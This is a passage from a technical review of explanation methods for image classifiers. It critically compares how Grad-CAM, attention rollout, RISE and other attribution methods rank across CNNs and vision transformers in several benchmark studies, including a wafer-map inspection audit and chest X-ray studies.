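| Sparseness | 61.6 | below 0.0001 | LIME, 1.1 | 0.74 |

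Sparseness rankings carry over best, largely because sparseness depends on each method's resolution. With only eight backbones, two methods' average ranks must differ by at least 5.34 places for the difference to be significant. In the Pointing Game, only the plain gradient and Input×Gradient rank significantly below SmoothGrad.

The correlation of 0.35 is an average over very different pairs of backbones. Recalculated from the published scores, the average is about 0.6 without the two EfficientViTs. It is also about 0.6 with all eight backbones but without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 alone, the correlation is 0.48, or 0.73 without Grad-CAM++.

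The same pattern is clearer in the outline scores, though these cover only six methods. The average correlation is about 0.4 across all eight backbones and about 0.8 without the EfficientViTs. A localisation ranking from ResNet-50 therefore predicted the rankings fairly well for the plain and hierarchical transformers but poorly for EfficientViT.

### Why LATEC reached the opposite conclusion

Klein and colleagues wrote in LATEC that rankings typically generalise well across networks. LATEC and the 2026 benchmark mostly measured different things, though. LATEC had no localisation metric, so it has no counterpart to the benchmark's 0.35. It also couldn't have found a failure on EfficientViT, because its only transformer for ordinary images was DeiT-S.

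The studies also combine their results differently. LATEC averages each method's rank over eleven faithfulness metrics, so changes on single metrics can cancel out. The averaged ranks had a correlation of 0.72 between the CNNs and DeiT. The 2026 benchmark uses two separate faithfulness metrics, one of which is close to noise. Low correlations between noisy rankings are weak evidence that the methods' true order changes.

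Both studies find that CAM methods transfer badly. In LATEC, Grad-CAM++ fell from near the top for robustness on the CNNs to near the bottom on DeiT, when applied to the same layer as in the 2026 benchmark. A one-off error is less likely because two groups found Grad-CAM++ unstable on a plain ViT. Nishankar and colleagues treat these failures as evidence against transfer, while Klein and colleagues treat them as exceptions to it.

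The overall correlations for robustness are almost the same, at 0.35 between the CNNs and DeiT in LATEC and 0.38 between backbones in the 2026 benchmark. But LATEC's correlation rises to 0.90 without the CAM methods and LRP, while in the 2026 benchmark the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Max-Sensitivity rises only from −0.14 to 0.28 without the CAM methods. LATEC's figure is probably less noisy because it averages six robustness metrics, while the newer study has one, measured with three nearby images and a single seed. However, the averaging could also hide a real change on Max-Sensitivity.

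LATEC keeps only positive scores, while Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values. Taking absolute values can move the peak of an Integrated Gradients or Input×Gradient map onto the wrong object, but it doesn't change a Grad-CAM map, which has no negative values. The 2026 benchmark may therefore rank signed methods too low on every backbone.

The benchmark is also limited to ImageNet photographs. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, includes fewer networks (ResNet-50, ViT-Base and the image-text model CLIP) but tests 11 methods on ten medical datasets as well as ImageNet.

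## Wafer-map inspection

Chip factories test every chip on a silicon wafer and plot the results as a wafer map, a round grid that shows which chips passed and which failed. The failures often form a pattern, such as a ring or a scratch, that points to a fault in production, so factories use classifiers to sort the maps by pattern. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, May 2026) audits the explanations of four such classifiers and proposes a general reason why an explanation method might suit one network and not another.

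The native-readout hypothesis is that an explanation method is more faithful the more directly it reads the operations that produce the prediction. Under this hypothesis, attention rollout counts as a direct reading of a ViT because it uses the attention weights that carry information to the class token, whereas Grad-CAM counts as indirect because it reconstructs importance from gradients. A coarse map also counts as less direct than a detailed one.

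### Four networks and their paired methods

The wafer maps come from WM-811K, which has 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes. About 85% of them have no defect pattern. Jia and colleagues resized each map to 64×64 pixels and trained four networks from scratch:

- ResNet18 with added attention blocks, which rescale the feature maps by learned weights for each channel and position;
- DenseNet121, a CNN in which each layer of a block receives the outputs of all the earlier ones;
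- Swin-Tiny, the hierarchical transformer;
- ViT-Tiny, a plain ViT with 4×4-pixel patches, which gives 256 patch tokens.

They used rollout on the ViT and Grad-CAM on the other three networks, then ran RISE with 4,000 masks on all four. They trained each network three times with different random seeds. They tested 198 maps per run, 22 from each class, for a total of 594 per network. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, next to macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all nine classes equally.

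| Network and paired method | Macro-F1 | Paired method | Random order | RISE | Paired method, blur instead of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

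The first two numeric columns are averages of three runs, and the rest come from one run. Rollout on the ViT has less than half the deletion score of any pairing that uses Grad-CAM, and it does best in eight of the nine classes. The exception is wafers that failed almost everywhere, where there is little for an explanation map to single out. Zeroing the top 10% of pixels lowered the ViT's confidence by 0.49 and the other networks' by 0.05 to 0.14.

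Removing pixels at random gives nearly the same deletion score on all four networks, as the random-order column shows, so comparing deletion scores between networks is safer here than usual. Grad-CAM did no better than random removal on the two CNNs, apart from a difference of 0.012 on ResNet18. The audit therefore compares a method that works on its network with one that hardly works on any of the others.

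### The five predictions

Jia and colleagues derive five predictions from the hypothesis and consider all of them supported on the wafer maps, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. Methods that read the network directly should have lower deletion and higher insertion scores. This held with zeros as the fill value. Rollout's insertion score was 0.693, against 0.480 to 0.534 for Grad-CAM.
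2. The faithfulness ranking should not depend on the accuracy ranking. The two rankings are exact opposites, which looks more like a strong relationship than none, though four networks are too few to tell.
3. The ranking should be the same for every random seed. It was, although ResNet18 and DenseNet121 were only 0.002 apart in one of the runs.
4. A black-box method used on every network should shrink the differences. RISE reduced the range of deletion scores from 0.32 to 0.04.
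5. A hierarchical transformer should suit Grad-CAM, as a CNN does, and not rollout. The evidence for this is weak.

### Why Swin is the telling case

Swin computes with attention, like the ViT, but keeps a spatial grid, like a CNN. Grad-CAM should fail on Swin if it needs convolutions, but work if it needs only a grid that feeds into the class scores. Testing it on Swin can therefore distinguish between these two explanations, which comparing a ResNet with a ViT could not do.

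Swin's score of 0.432 lies between the ViT's and the CNNs', and Jia and colleagues conclude that the grid is the deciding factor. But Grad-CAM barely beat a random order on Swin. In the run that included both, it scored 0.440 on deletion against 0.475 for random, and 0.448 on insertion against 0.453. Swin resembles the CNNs here mostly in that Grad-CAM does badly on all three. Rollout can't run on Swin, so there was no second internal method to compare with Grad-CAM.

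The size of the grid may explain more than the hypothesis does. Swin's last grid on a 64×64 picture has only 2×2 cells, so its Grad-CAM map is four numbers stretched over the whole wafer, which is too coarse to trace a scratch however directly the map reflects the network. A standard ResNet18 or DenseNet121 shrinks a picture by the same factor, so their maps were probably just as coarse. That would fit the examples, in which ResNet18's maps show nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. Rollout's maps, by contrast, were built from 256 patches.

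Which method is more direct is also debatable. On a CNN that averages its last grid, Grad-CAM returns the positive part of each cell's share of the class score, while rollout does not use the class scores. If the audit's ResNet18 averages its last grid, as is usual, Grad-CAM could equally be called the direct method, and the hypothesis would then predict the wrong winner.

### Two ablations on the ViT

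The main comparison changes both the network and the method, so Jia and colleagues also tried other methods on the same ViT. The class token's attention in the last layer alone had a deletion score of 0.367. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random deletion order.

They use these figures to divide the gap of about 0.30 between rollout on the ViT and Grad-CAM on the CNNs. They estimate the effect of reading the network directly from the step from Grad-CAM to last-layer attention (0.125), which is about 42% of the gap. The step from one layer to all twelve (0.156) accounts for another 52%. They describe the split as approximate because it depends on the order of the changes.

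The 42% probably comes from a blank map. The audit applied Grad-CAM to the ViT's last encoder layer, where the patch tokens' gradients are zero. MMPretrain's *cam visualization*, the documentation of a software library for image classifiers, warns users not to choose the last attention block's output for this reason. The ViT's Grad-CAM map in the audit's own example is blank, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the network not being a CNN. A blank map gives no ranking, so the deletion order depends on how ties are broken, and a score near random is expected. The score does not show how well Grad-CAM would work if applied one step earlier in the network.

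This also weakens their reply to the objection about coarse maps. They argue that fine patches can't be the reason for rollout's success, because Grad-CAM had the same patches on the ViT and still failed. But Grad-CAM's map was blank, so it can't show whether fine patches help. They suggest a better test, which is to use a ViT with larger patches.

The comparison between one layer and twelve is sounder because both maps come from working attention weights. But the benefit of using every layer may not generalize. In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.407 for last-layer attention and 0.413 for rollout.

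Wafer maps may also suit rollout unusually well. Rollout produces the same explanation map for every class, which does little harm when the image contains a single pattern. In Su and Luo's test on photographs with objects from two classes, rollout scored 0.148, while three methods that use gradients or relevance scored between 0.403 and 0.463 (higher is better).

### Blurring the pixels instead of zeroing them

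Rollout's advantage disappears when the test blurs the removed pixels, and both CNNs overtake both transformers. The order within each pair stays the same, with ResNet18 ahead of DenseNet121 and the ViT just ahead of Swin.

Jia and colleagues defend zeros as the right choice for wafers because zero is the background value and removes the failed chips completely. Blur mixes in neighbouring pixels, so part of a compact cluster of failures may remain visible. A map that correctly marks a few small spots would then look worse than it is. Their argument is plausible. They treat the reversal as a limit on the hypothesis rather than a refutation.

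However, they also concede that zeros can produce wafers unlike any in the training data. Zeros can leave a hole in the middle of a wafer, where a region without defects would be full of chips that passed. Replacing removed pixels with the value for a passing chip would avoid both the hole and the leftover evidence, but the audit did not test this. It also has no random-order scores under blur, so one can't tell whether ResNet18's 0.559 is a good result or only the best of several poor ones.

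### RISE as a common control

RISE beat the paired method on every network, by a wide margin even on the ViT (0.093 against 0.221 in the same run). Its insertion scores were between 0.818 and 0.858. Jia and colleagues infer that the differences between the pairs come from the explanation methods, not the networks. That is reasonable for the CNNs, because removing certain pixels quickly destroys the prediction and Grad-CAM failed to find those pixels.

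Some of RISE's lead comes from its similarity to the test, since both set pixels to zero and record the predicted class's probability. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects that tests of this kind mainly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the metric. The objection applies equally to the original RISE paper, where Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE beat Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion. Testing RISE with blur would have been a useful check, but the audit used blur only with the paired methods.

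The narrow range under RISE is also less informative than it looks. The audit's deletion curve has 20 steps, so a map that took the network's confidence from 1 to 0 at the first step would still score about 0.025. Scores around 0.1 are already close to that minimum, so they can't differ much between networks.

RISE also poses a problem for the hypothesis, because it has the best scores without using anything inside the network. Jia and colleagues reply that the hypothesis applies only to comparisons between methods tied to an architecture, and that it is "diagnostic rather than normative". With that restriction, the result doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but it does mean that a method can be faithful without using the network's internals.

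### The less accurate classifier

ViT-Tiny is about 10 points behind the CNNs on macro-F1. A weaker classifier might rely on a few obvious pixels, which would make its maps easier to get right. To address this, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on the 140 wafer maps that all four networks classified correctly. The scores barely changed, at 0.216 for the ViT and 0.452 to 0.554 for the others.

This removes the ViT's mistakes from the comparison, but their claim that it rules out accuracy as the cause is too strong, because the ViT might rely on fewer pixels even when it is right. The RISE control is a better answer. If the ViT's predictions were easier to destroy, RISE should have scored lower on it than on the other networks, but it scored about the same on the ViT as on ResNet18. The random-order scores support the same conclusion.

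A fairer comparison should be possible, because *Semiconductor Wafer Map Defect Classification with Tiny Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that a ViT-Tiny outperformed CNN-based models on another wafer dataset, one with overlapping defects.

### A different result on photographs

Jia and colleagues then repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of manufactured objects and materials in 15 categories. The networks only classified each item as good or defective. This time they were pretrained on ImageNet, and each had a single run. The scores below come from 200 photographs of defective items. Overlap is measured between the paired method's map and the labelled defect.

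| Network | Deletion: paired / RISE | Insertion: paired / RISE | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 / 0.886 | 0.846 / 0.905 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 / 0.709 | 0.909 / 0.927 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 / 0.938 | 0.944 / 0.937 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.770 / 0.656 | 0.855 / 0.792 | 0.244 |

Rollout had the best deletion score of the four pairs but now has the worst, and RISE no longer narrows the gap between the networks. So the predictions about direct readings and black-box methods both fail here. Jia and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained networks differ more in what they have learned, and that the ViT's attention is poorly aligned with the new task. They don't claim to know which explanation is right, because they have only one run and the ViT is less accurate.

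They do see support for their view of Swin in the deletion scores, where Grad-CAM beats RISE on Swin and both CNNs, while RISE beats rollout on the ViT. The pattern doesn't hold for insertion, where RISE is ahead on ResNet18 and Swin, and rollout is ahead on the ViT. The ViT's deletion result also depends on the size of RISE's masks. With two finer mask grids, RISE scored 0.989 and 0.914, worse than rollout, though on only 50 photographs.

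The two-class task may be part of the problem. Insertion starts from an empty picture, so an average near 0.94 on DenseNet121 means the network predicted a defect with high confidence while most of the photograph was hidden. It may classify the blank area as a defect. Removing the real defect would then barely change the score, leaving RISE almost no difference to measure. If every masked picture gets the same score, RISE returns the average of its masks, whatever the photograph shows. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes cases in which RISE gives almost the same map for every image. Checking the MVTec maps for this would be easy. Random-order scores would also help, but the audit gives them only for the wafers.

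Rollout overlaps most with the labelled defects despite its poor deletion score. Jia and colleagues take this as a warning against using localisation as a substitute for faithfulness. But the overlap scores are rough because the audit counts the top half of every map as marked, which keeps the score low for any small defect.

They recommend Grad-CAM for networks with a spatial grid and rollout for ViTs with a class token. The wafer results give little reason to trust Grad-CAM on the CNNs, where its order was no better than random. They also recommend comparing a map with a random order and with RISE, and trying more than one fill value, before showing the map to an inspector. This advice has better support. They suggest keeping RISE for offline checks because it needs 4,000 runs of the network per picture, while rollout needs one.

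## Maps from networks that differ in architecture, size or training

If the same method highlights the ship on one network and the water on another, the method may have failed on one of them, or the second network may really recognise ships by the water. The maps alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. That also requires checking what each network outputs when it is given only the highlighted regions, and how much maps differ between networks that should behave alike.

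### How many parts a decision needs

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) looks for differences in how 13 networks combine evidence, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The method divides each picture into a 7×7 grid and searches for small sets of patches that are enough for the prediction when everything else is blurred. A set qualifies if the class keeps at least 90% of its full-picture probability and no smaller set within it meets that threshold. The search usually finds several such sets per picture.

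Jiang and colleagues then use sub-explanation counting. Starting from each set, they remove one patch at a time, follow every branch until the probability falls below half its value for the full picture, and count the subsets they pass on the way. If there are many, losing a patch lowers the network's confidence only slightly, and they call the network compositional. A disjunctive network needs fewer patches and can use any of several alternative sets, but its confidence drops quickly when a set is incomplete. The original zebra network is an extreme example of a disjunctive network, because either striped patch is enough, which gives it two sets of one patch each and no sub-explanations.

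| Network | Sets per picture | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| PiT-S (transformer) | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
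| LeViT-256 (transformer), taught by a CNN | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

ConvNeXt and the transformers trained without a CNN teacher average thousands of sub-explanations, while the other networks average hundreds. The gap is larger than the variation between training runs. Three DeiT-S networks trained from different seeds averaged 3,731 sub-explanations, with a standard deviation of 1,257, while three trained with a CNN teacher averaged 432. On many individual pictures, however, all the networks used similar sets.

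ConvNeXt is compositional but has no attention, so attention can't be the cause. To find what is, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and Swin with one change at a time. Smaller filters or attention windows cut the count by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation in these smaller versions cut it by a further 78%, from 3,090 to 673 on ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 on Swin. Group normalisation, which rescales groups of feature maps together, kept the count high.

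One suggestion is that batch normalisation lets a few feature maps dominate because it rescales each one separately, and the activations in the last block fit this. But normalisation isn't the only cause, because DeiT-S's count still falls by four fifths when it learns from a CNN teacher, even though it keeps its layer normalisation.

Networks with larger sets have more subsets to count, since a set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of six has only 62. This can't explain the normalisation result on ConvNeXt, where the average set size hardly changed (6.56 and 6.50 patches). But a few pictures with large sets can dominate an average count. Ten sets of six patches have at most 620 distinct smaller subsets, so ConvNeXt's 5,360 must come from some pictures with much larger sets, or from counting the same subset more than once.

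The fill value matters here too. Replacing blur with grey cut Swin-T's count from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt's from 5,360 to 769, but ResNet50's only from 297 to 234. Swin-T still had the highest count, but it fell from about 24 times ResNet50's to about 6 times. Swin-T's sets were larger than ResNet50's with blur (8.0 patches against 7.3) but smaller with grey (7.0 against 7.7).

If some networks really are compositional and others disjunctive, the difference also affects how well attribution methods work. Occlusion misses redundant evidence, so it should work better on a compositional network than on a disjunctive one. A method's rank could then change between two networks even if its code is correct and attention poses no special difficulty for it.

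### Testing one network's map on another network

Jiang and colleagues also test whether different networks use the same parts of a picture. In cross-testing, they draw a map from one network, reveal pixels to a second network in the order the map ranks them, and compute the second network's insertion score. They rescale the score so that 0 is the second network's average confidence on fully blurred pictures and 1 is its confidence on full ones. The score can exceed 1 because a network is sometimes more confident when part of the picture is hidden.

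The maps come from iGOS++, a white-box method that adjusts a mask so that showing the marked pixels raises the class score and hiding them lowers it. Each row below is a network under test, and each column is the network used to generate the map.

| Tested on | VGG19 map | ResNet50 map | ConvNeXt-T map | Swin-T map | DeiT-S map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
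| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

Every network does best with its own map. The older CNNs' maps work fairly well on the newer networks, but ConvNeXt's map works poorly on VGG19. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older CNNs use fewer features, mostly a subset of those the newer networks use. When they plot the networks by similarity, the older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts and transformers form separate groups. A transformer trained with a CNN teacher is closer to the CNNs than one trained without.

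The scores are weaker evidence about architecture than they appear in the plot. Swin-T-4 differs from Swin-T mainly in the size of its early attention windows, yet its map scores 0.831 on Swin-T, barely more than VGG19's 0.824. ResNet50-C1 and ResNet50-C2 share an architecture and differ in training, yet C2's map scores 0.838 on C1, below VGG19's 0.855 and C1's own 0.911. Much of the drop in score therefore seems to come from using a map from any other trained network. iGOS++ also fits its mask to one network, which gives that network an advantage. A second Swin-T trained from another random seed would have been a useful control, similar to the one Jain and colleagues used for LIME.

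Cross-testing can also expose a faulty method. Jiang and colleagues repeated it with Score-CAM on eight networks. On the seven other than VGG19, VGG19's map had a better insertion score than the network's own map. On ConvNeXt-T, for example, VGG19's map scored 0.752 and the network's own scored 0.632, and on Swin-T the scores were 0.706 and 0.679. On deletion, the network's own map did better on four of the seven. A map of what a network uses should normally score better on that network than another network's map does, so differences between Score-CAM maps are poor evidence that these networks use different parts of the image.

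### Similar accuracy, different maps

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pre-trained CNNs to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, with a dataset of 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. They froze each network and trained a small prediction head on it ten times, with a new random seed and a new split of the data each time.

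The table shows how well each network's predictions correlate with the human ratings and how closely its ten maps agree. Agreement is the average correlation between two maps, followed by the overlap of their top 5% of pixels (1 means identical). Barlow Twins is a ResNet pre-trained without labels.

| Network | Correlation with ratings | Grad-CAM agreement | LIME agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.85 / 0.47 |
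| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.52 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.43 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.46 | 0.76 / 0.39 |

Agreement between architectures was much lower. It was low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. For occlusion with squares of three sizes, it was close to zero, except between the two VGGs (0.35). Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network can predict human judgments well even when its maps don't show which cues people use.

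The study's design partly explains the contrast. The ten versions of a network share frozen features and differ only in the head and the data split, so their maps were likely to agree. Maps from ten networks trained from scratch might agree much less.

Some of the disagreement arises because the VGGs used different information from the other networks, as their predictions show independently of the maps. Ratings of authenticity and image quality correlate at 0.84, so a network can predict authenticity well by judging quality. With quality held constant, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks and about zero for both VGGs. The VGGs' Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other networks.

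Other differences may come from how Re Depaolini and Hasson applied Grad-CAM. On DenseNet161 they used the last convolution in the final block, which produces only 48 of the 2,208 feature maps that reach the head. Grad-CAM's maps leave out the rest, which may also be why they varied so much between runs on DenseNet161. A weakness of LIME is that its linear model captured only about 44 to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs on masked pictures.

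Networks with similar accuracy can also behave differently. Two networks that each correlate at 0.5 with the ratings could in principle correlate negatively with each other. Averaging the predictions of all 60 heads gave a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best single architecture in that experiment. This suggests that the networks have partly different information, though averaging also removes noise.

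All six networks are CNNs, so if a ResNet and a ViT produce different maps, the difference might be no greater than between two CNNs. Comparing only one network of each kind isn't enough to find out.

### Larger networks and labelled regions

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested whether larger networks attend more precisely to the relevant object. It compared five ResNets, four DenseNets, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, which range from 7 to 303 million parameters. Seven of the nine CNNs were trained from scratch, while the other two and both ViTs were pre-trained. Each network had three training runs on each of three yes-or-no tasks, with labelled masks for COVID-19 infections and collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays, and for pets in photographs.

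Cedro and Chlebus used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation. The last is a black-box method that swaps a 16×16 patch with the same patch from other pictures and records how the output changes. They scored the maps in two ways. Relevance Rank Accuracy takes as many top-scored pixels as the mask *B* contains and reports the share that falls inside it:

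$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap B|}{K}, \qquad K = |B|,$$

where $P_K$ is the set of the *K* highest-scored pixels. A random map scores the mask's share of the picture, on average 0.18 for COVID-19, 0.30 for pets and 0.014 for pneumothorax. Their own metric, Dual-Polarity Precision, rewards positive scores inside the mask and negative scores outside it:

$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_{i\in B} a_i^{+}}{\sum_i a_i^{+}} + \frac{\sum_{i\notin B} a_i^{-}}{\sum_i a_i^{-}}\right),$$

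with $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ for the sizes of the positive and negative parts of pixel *i*'s score.

Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 tests for an effect of size within the ResNets, DenseNets and ViTs. After correction for multiple testing, 42 were significant, and the largest network came first in 11 of those. They report this as 12%, but that is the share of all 90 tests, and the share of the significant ones is 26%. If size had no effect, the largest network would come first a quarter of the time in a family of four and half the time in a family of two. These results therefore don't show that larger networks have better-placed maps. Most of the differences were also very small.

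The table gives the rank accuracy for the smallest and largest network in each family, on COVID-19 scans and then on pets.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.32 / 0.37 | 0.21 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
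| ViT-B/16 | 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Random map | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.30 |

Integrated Gradients does about equally well on the CNNs and the ViTs, and never much better than chance. Grad-CAM looks worse on the ViTs, but probably because of the choice of layer. Cedro and Chlebus used the normalisation layer after the last block's attention, where the patch tokens normally have no gradient, as in the wafer-map audit. Shuffling the image's pixels also changed the ViTs' Grad-CAM maps by 0.000. These Grad-CAM results can't show how architecture or size affects localisation.

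Dual-Polarity Precision adds little for gradient methods. If positive and negative scores have the same spatial distribution, the metric is 0.5 even when all of them lie on the object. The three signed gradient methods score between 0.495 and 0.504 on every network and dataset, so 27 of the 90 tests compare nearly identical numbers. Grad-CAM has no negative scores and can reach at most 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus use 0 as the baseline for Grad-CAM, but a constant map would score half the fraction of the image covered by the mask. For pets, that score is 0.149, and Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 scores only slightly higher, at 0.155.

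On pneumothorax, rank accuracy was between 0.009 and 0.033, although most of the networks classified the scans fairly well. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the annotated region. That is possible, but a 7×7 Grad-CAM map is also too coarse to match the masks closely, because the average mask covers 709 pixels and each cell of the map covers 1,024. Some of the gradient maps on DenseNets scored more than twice the chance level.

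Pre-training made no consistent difference either. Of the 60 tests of pre-training, 30 were significant, half favoring pre-trained networks and half favoring networks trained from scratch. ImageNet pre-training did raise Grad-CAM's rank accuracy for ResNet-50 on pets from 0.37 to 0.46. The result for DenseNet is less useful because the version pre-trained on chest X-rays failed to converge on two of the three datasets.

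An earlier study, *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), used the same family of COVID-19 scans but helps little with comparing architectures, because it tested one ViT and no CNN. It compared three explanation methods on 300 images, without masks. Chefer's LRP method had the best faithfulness correlation (0.16), followed by attention rollout (0.10) and LIME (0.07). Chefer's method scored 0.22 on healthy scans but only 0.07 on COVID-19 scans, so a method can have the best average and still produce poor maps for the class that matters most.

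Rollout may have ranked second by chance. Because rollout isn't tied to a class, Komorowski and colleagues took the absolute value of its correlation on each image, which turns chance negative results into positive ones. Random correlations centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.125 would have absolute values with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.075, close to the reported 0.10 and 0.08. LIME was at a disadvantage because the researchers reduced each of its maps to two superpixels with equal scores.

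*Is our attention misplaced?* compares a ViT's attention heads and a ResNet50's important pixels with radiologists' marks on chest X-rays. Because it uses a different explanation method for each network, it can't show whether differences in the results come from the networks or the methods.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Training can change a network's maps even when the architecture stays the same. In their chest X-ray study, Elangovan and Ting started DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 with ImageNet features. They trained only the classification head for the first ten epochs, then the whole network for the next ten. They compared maps from epoch 8 with maps from epoch 19, using only the 2,430 test scans that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so the changes can't come from corrected mistakes.

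To measure overlap, they scaled each map from 0 to 1 and compared the regions above 0.2. They also measured the correlation between the full maps. Higher values on both measures mean the maps are more stable.

| Method and measure | DenseNet201 | InceptionV3 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, overlap | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.519 |
| LayerCAM, correlation | 0.368 | 0.220 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++, overlap | 0.690 | 0.643 | 0.383 |
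| Grad-CAM++, correlation | 0.345 | 0.386 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap places between the two methods when stability is measured by overlap, the reversal that Elangovan and Ting emphasise. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of method. When stability is measured by correlation, InceptionV3 is the least stable network under LayerCAM, and ResNet50V2 is the most stable under both methods.

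High overlap may just mean that the maps are broad. Two unrelated regions that each cover 87.5% of a picture would overlap by about 0.78 on average, the same as InceptionV3's LayerCAM score. Broad maps are a plausible explanation for that score because InceptionV3's correlation is low.

The averages also give tuberculosis more than half the total weight, because it is the rarest of the five classes. Without class weights, InceptionV3's lead over DenseNet201 under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019. The explanation method changes which of these two networks has the higher overlap only for pneumonia. DenseNet201 leads on healthy and COVID-19 scans under both methods, and InceptionV3 leads on tuberculosis and lung opacity under both.

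Elangovan and Ting answer three objections to testing stability with several methods, one of which is that a single well-chosen method should be enough. They reply that there is no accepted rule for matching methods to architectures, and that a stable result under one method doesn't guarantee a stable result under another. Their overlap scores support the second point, though less strongly than Elangovan and Ting suggest.

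Another objection is that unstable maps don't matter if the predictions stay accurate. One reply is that doctors are unlikely to trust a system that gives the same correct diagnosis for different apparent reasons. However, fine-tuning changes the network's features, so a faithful map may have to change too.

A third objection is that the methods measure different things, so they should be expected to disagree. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, and argue that this is why no single method can support a general claim about stability. The argument is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with their advice to prefer DenseNet201 because its overlap scores are similar under both methods. Both methods are related to Grad-CAM, and their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Elangovan and Ting tested only CNNs, so it is still unknown whether fine-tuning changes a ViT's maps more or less than a CNN's.
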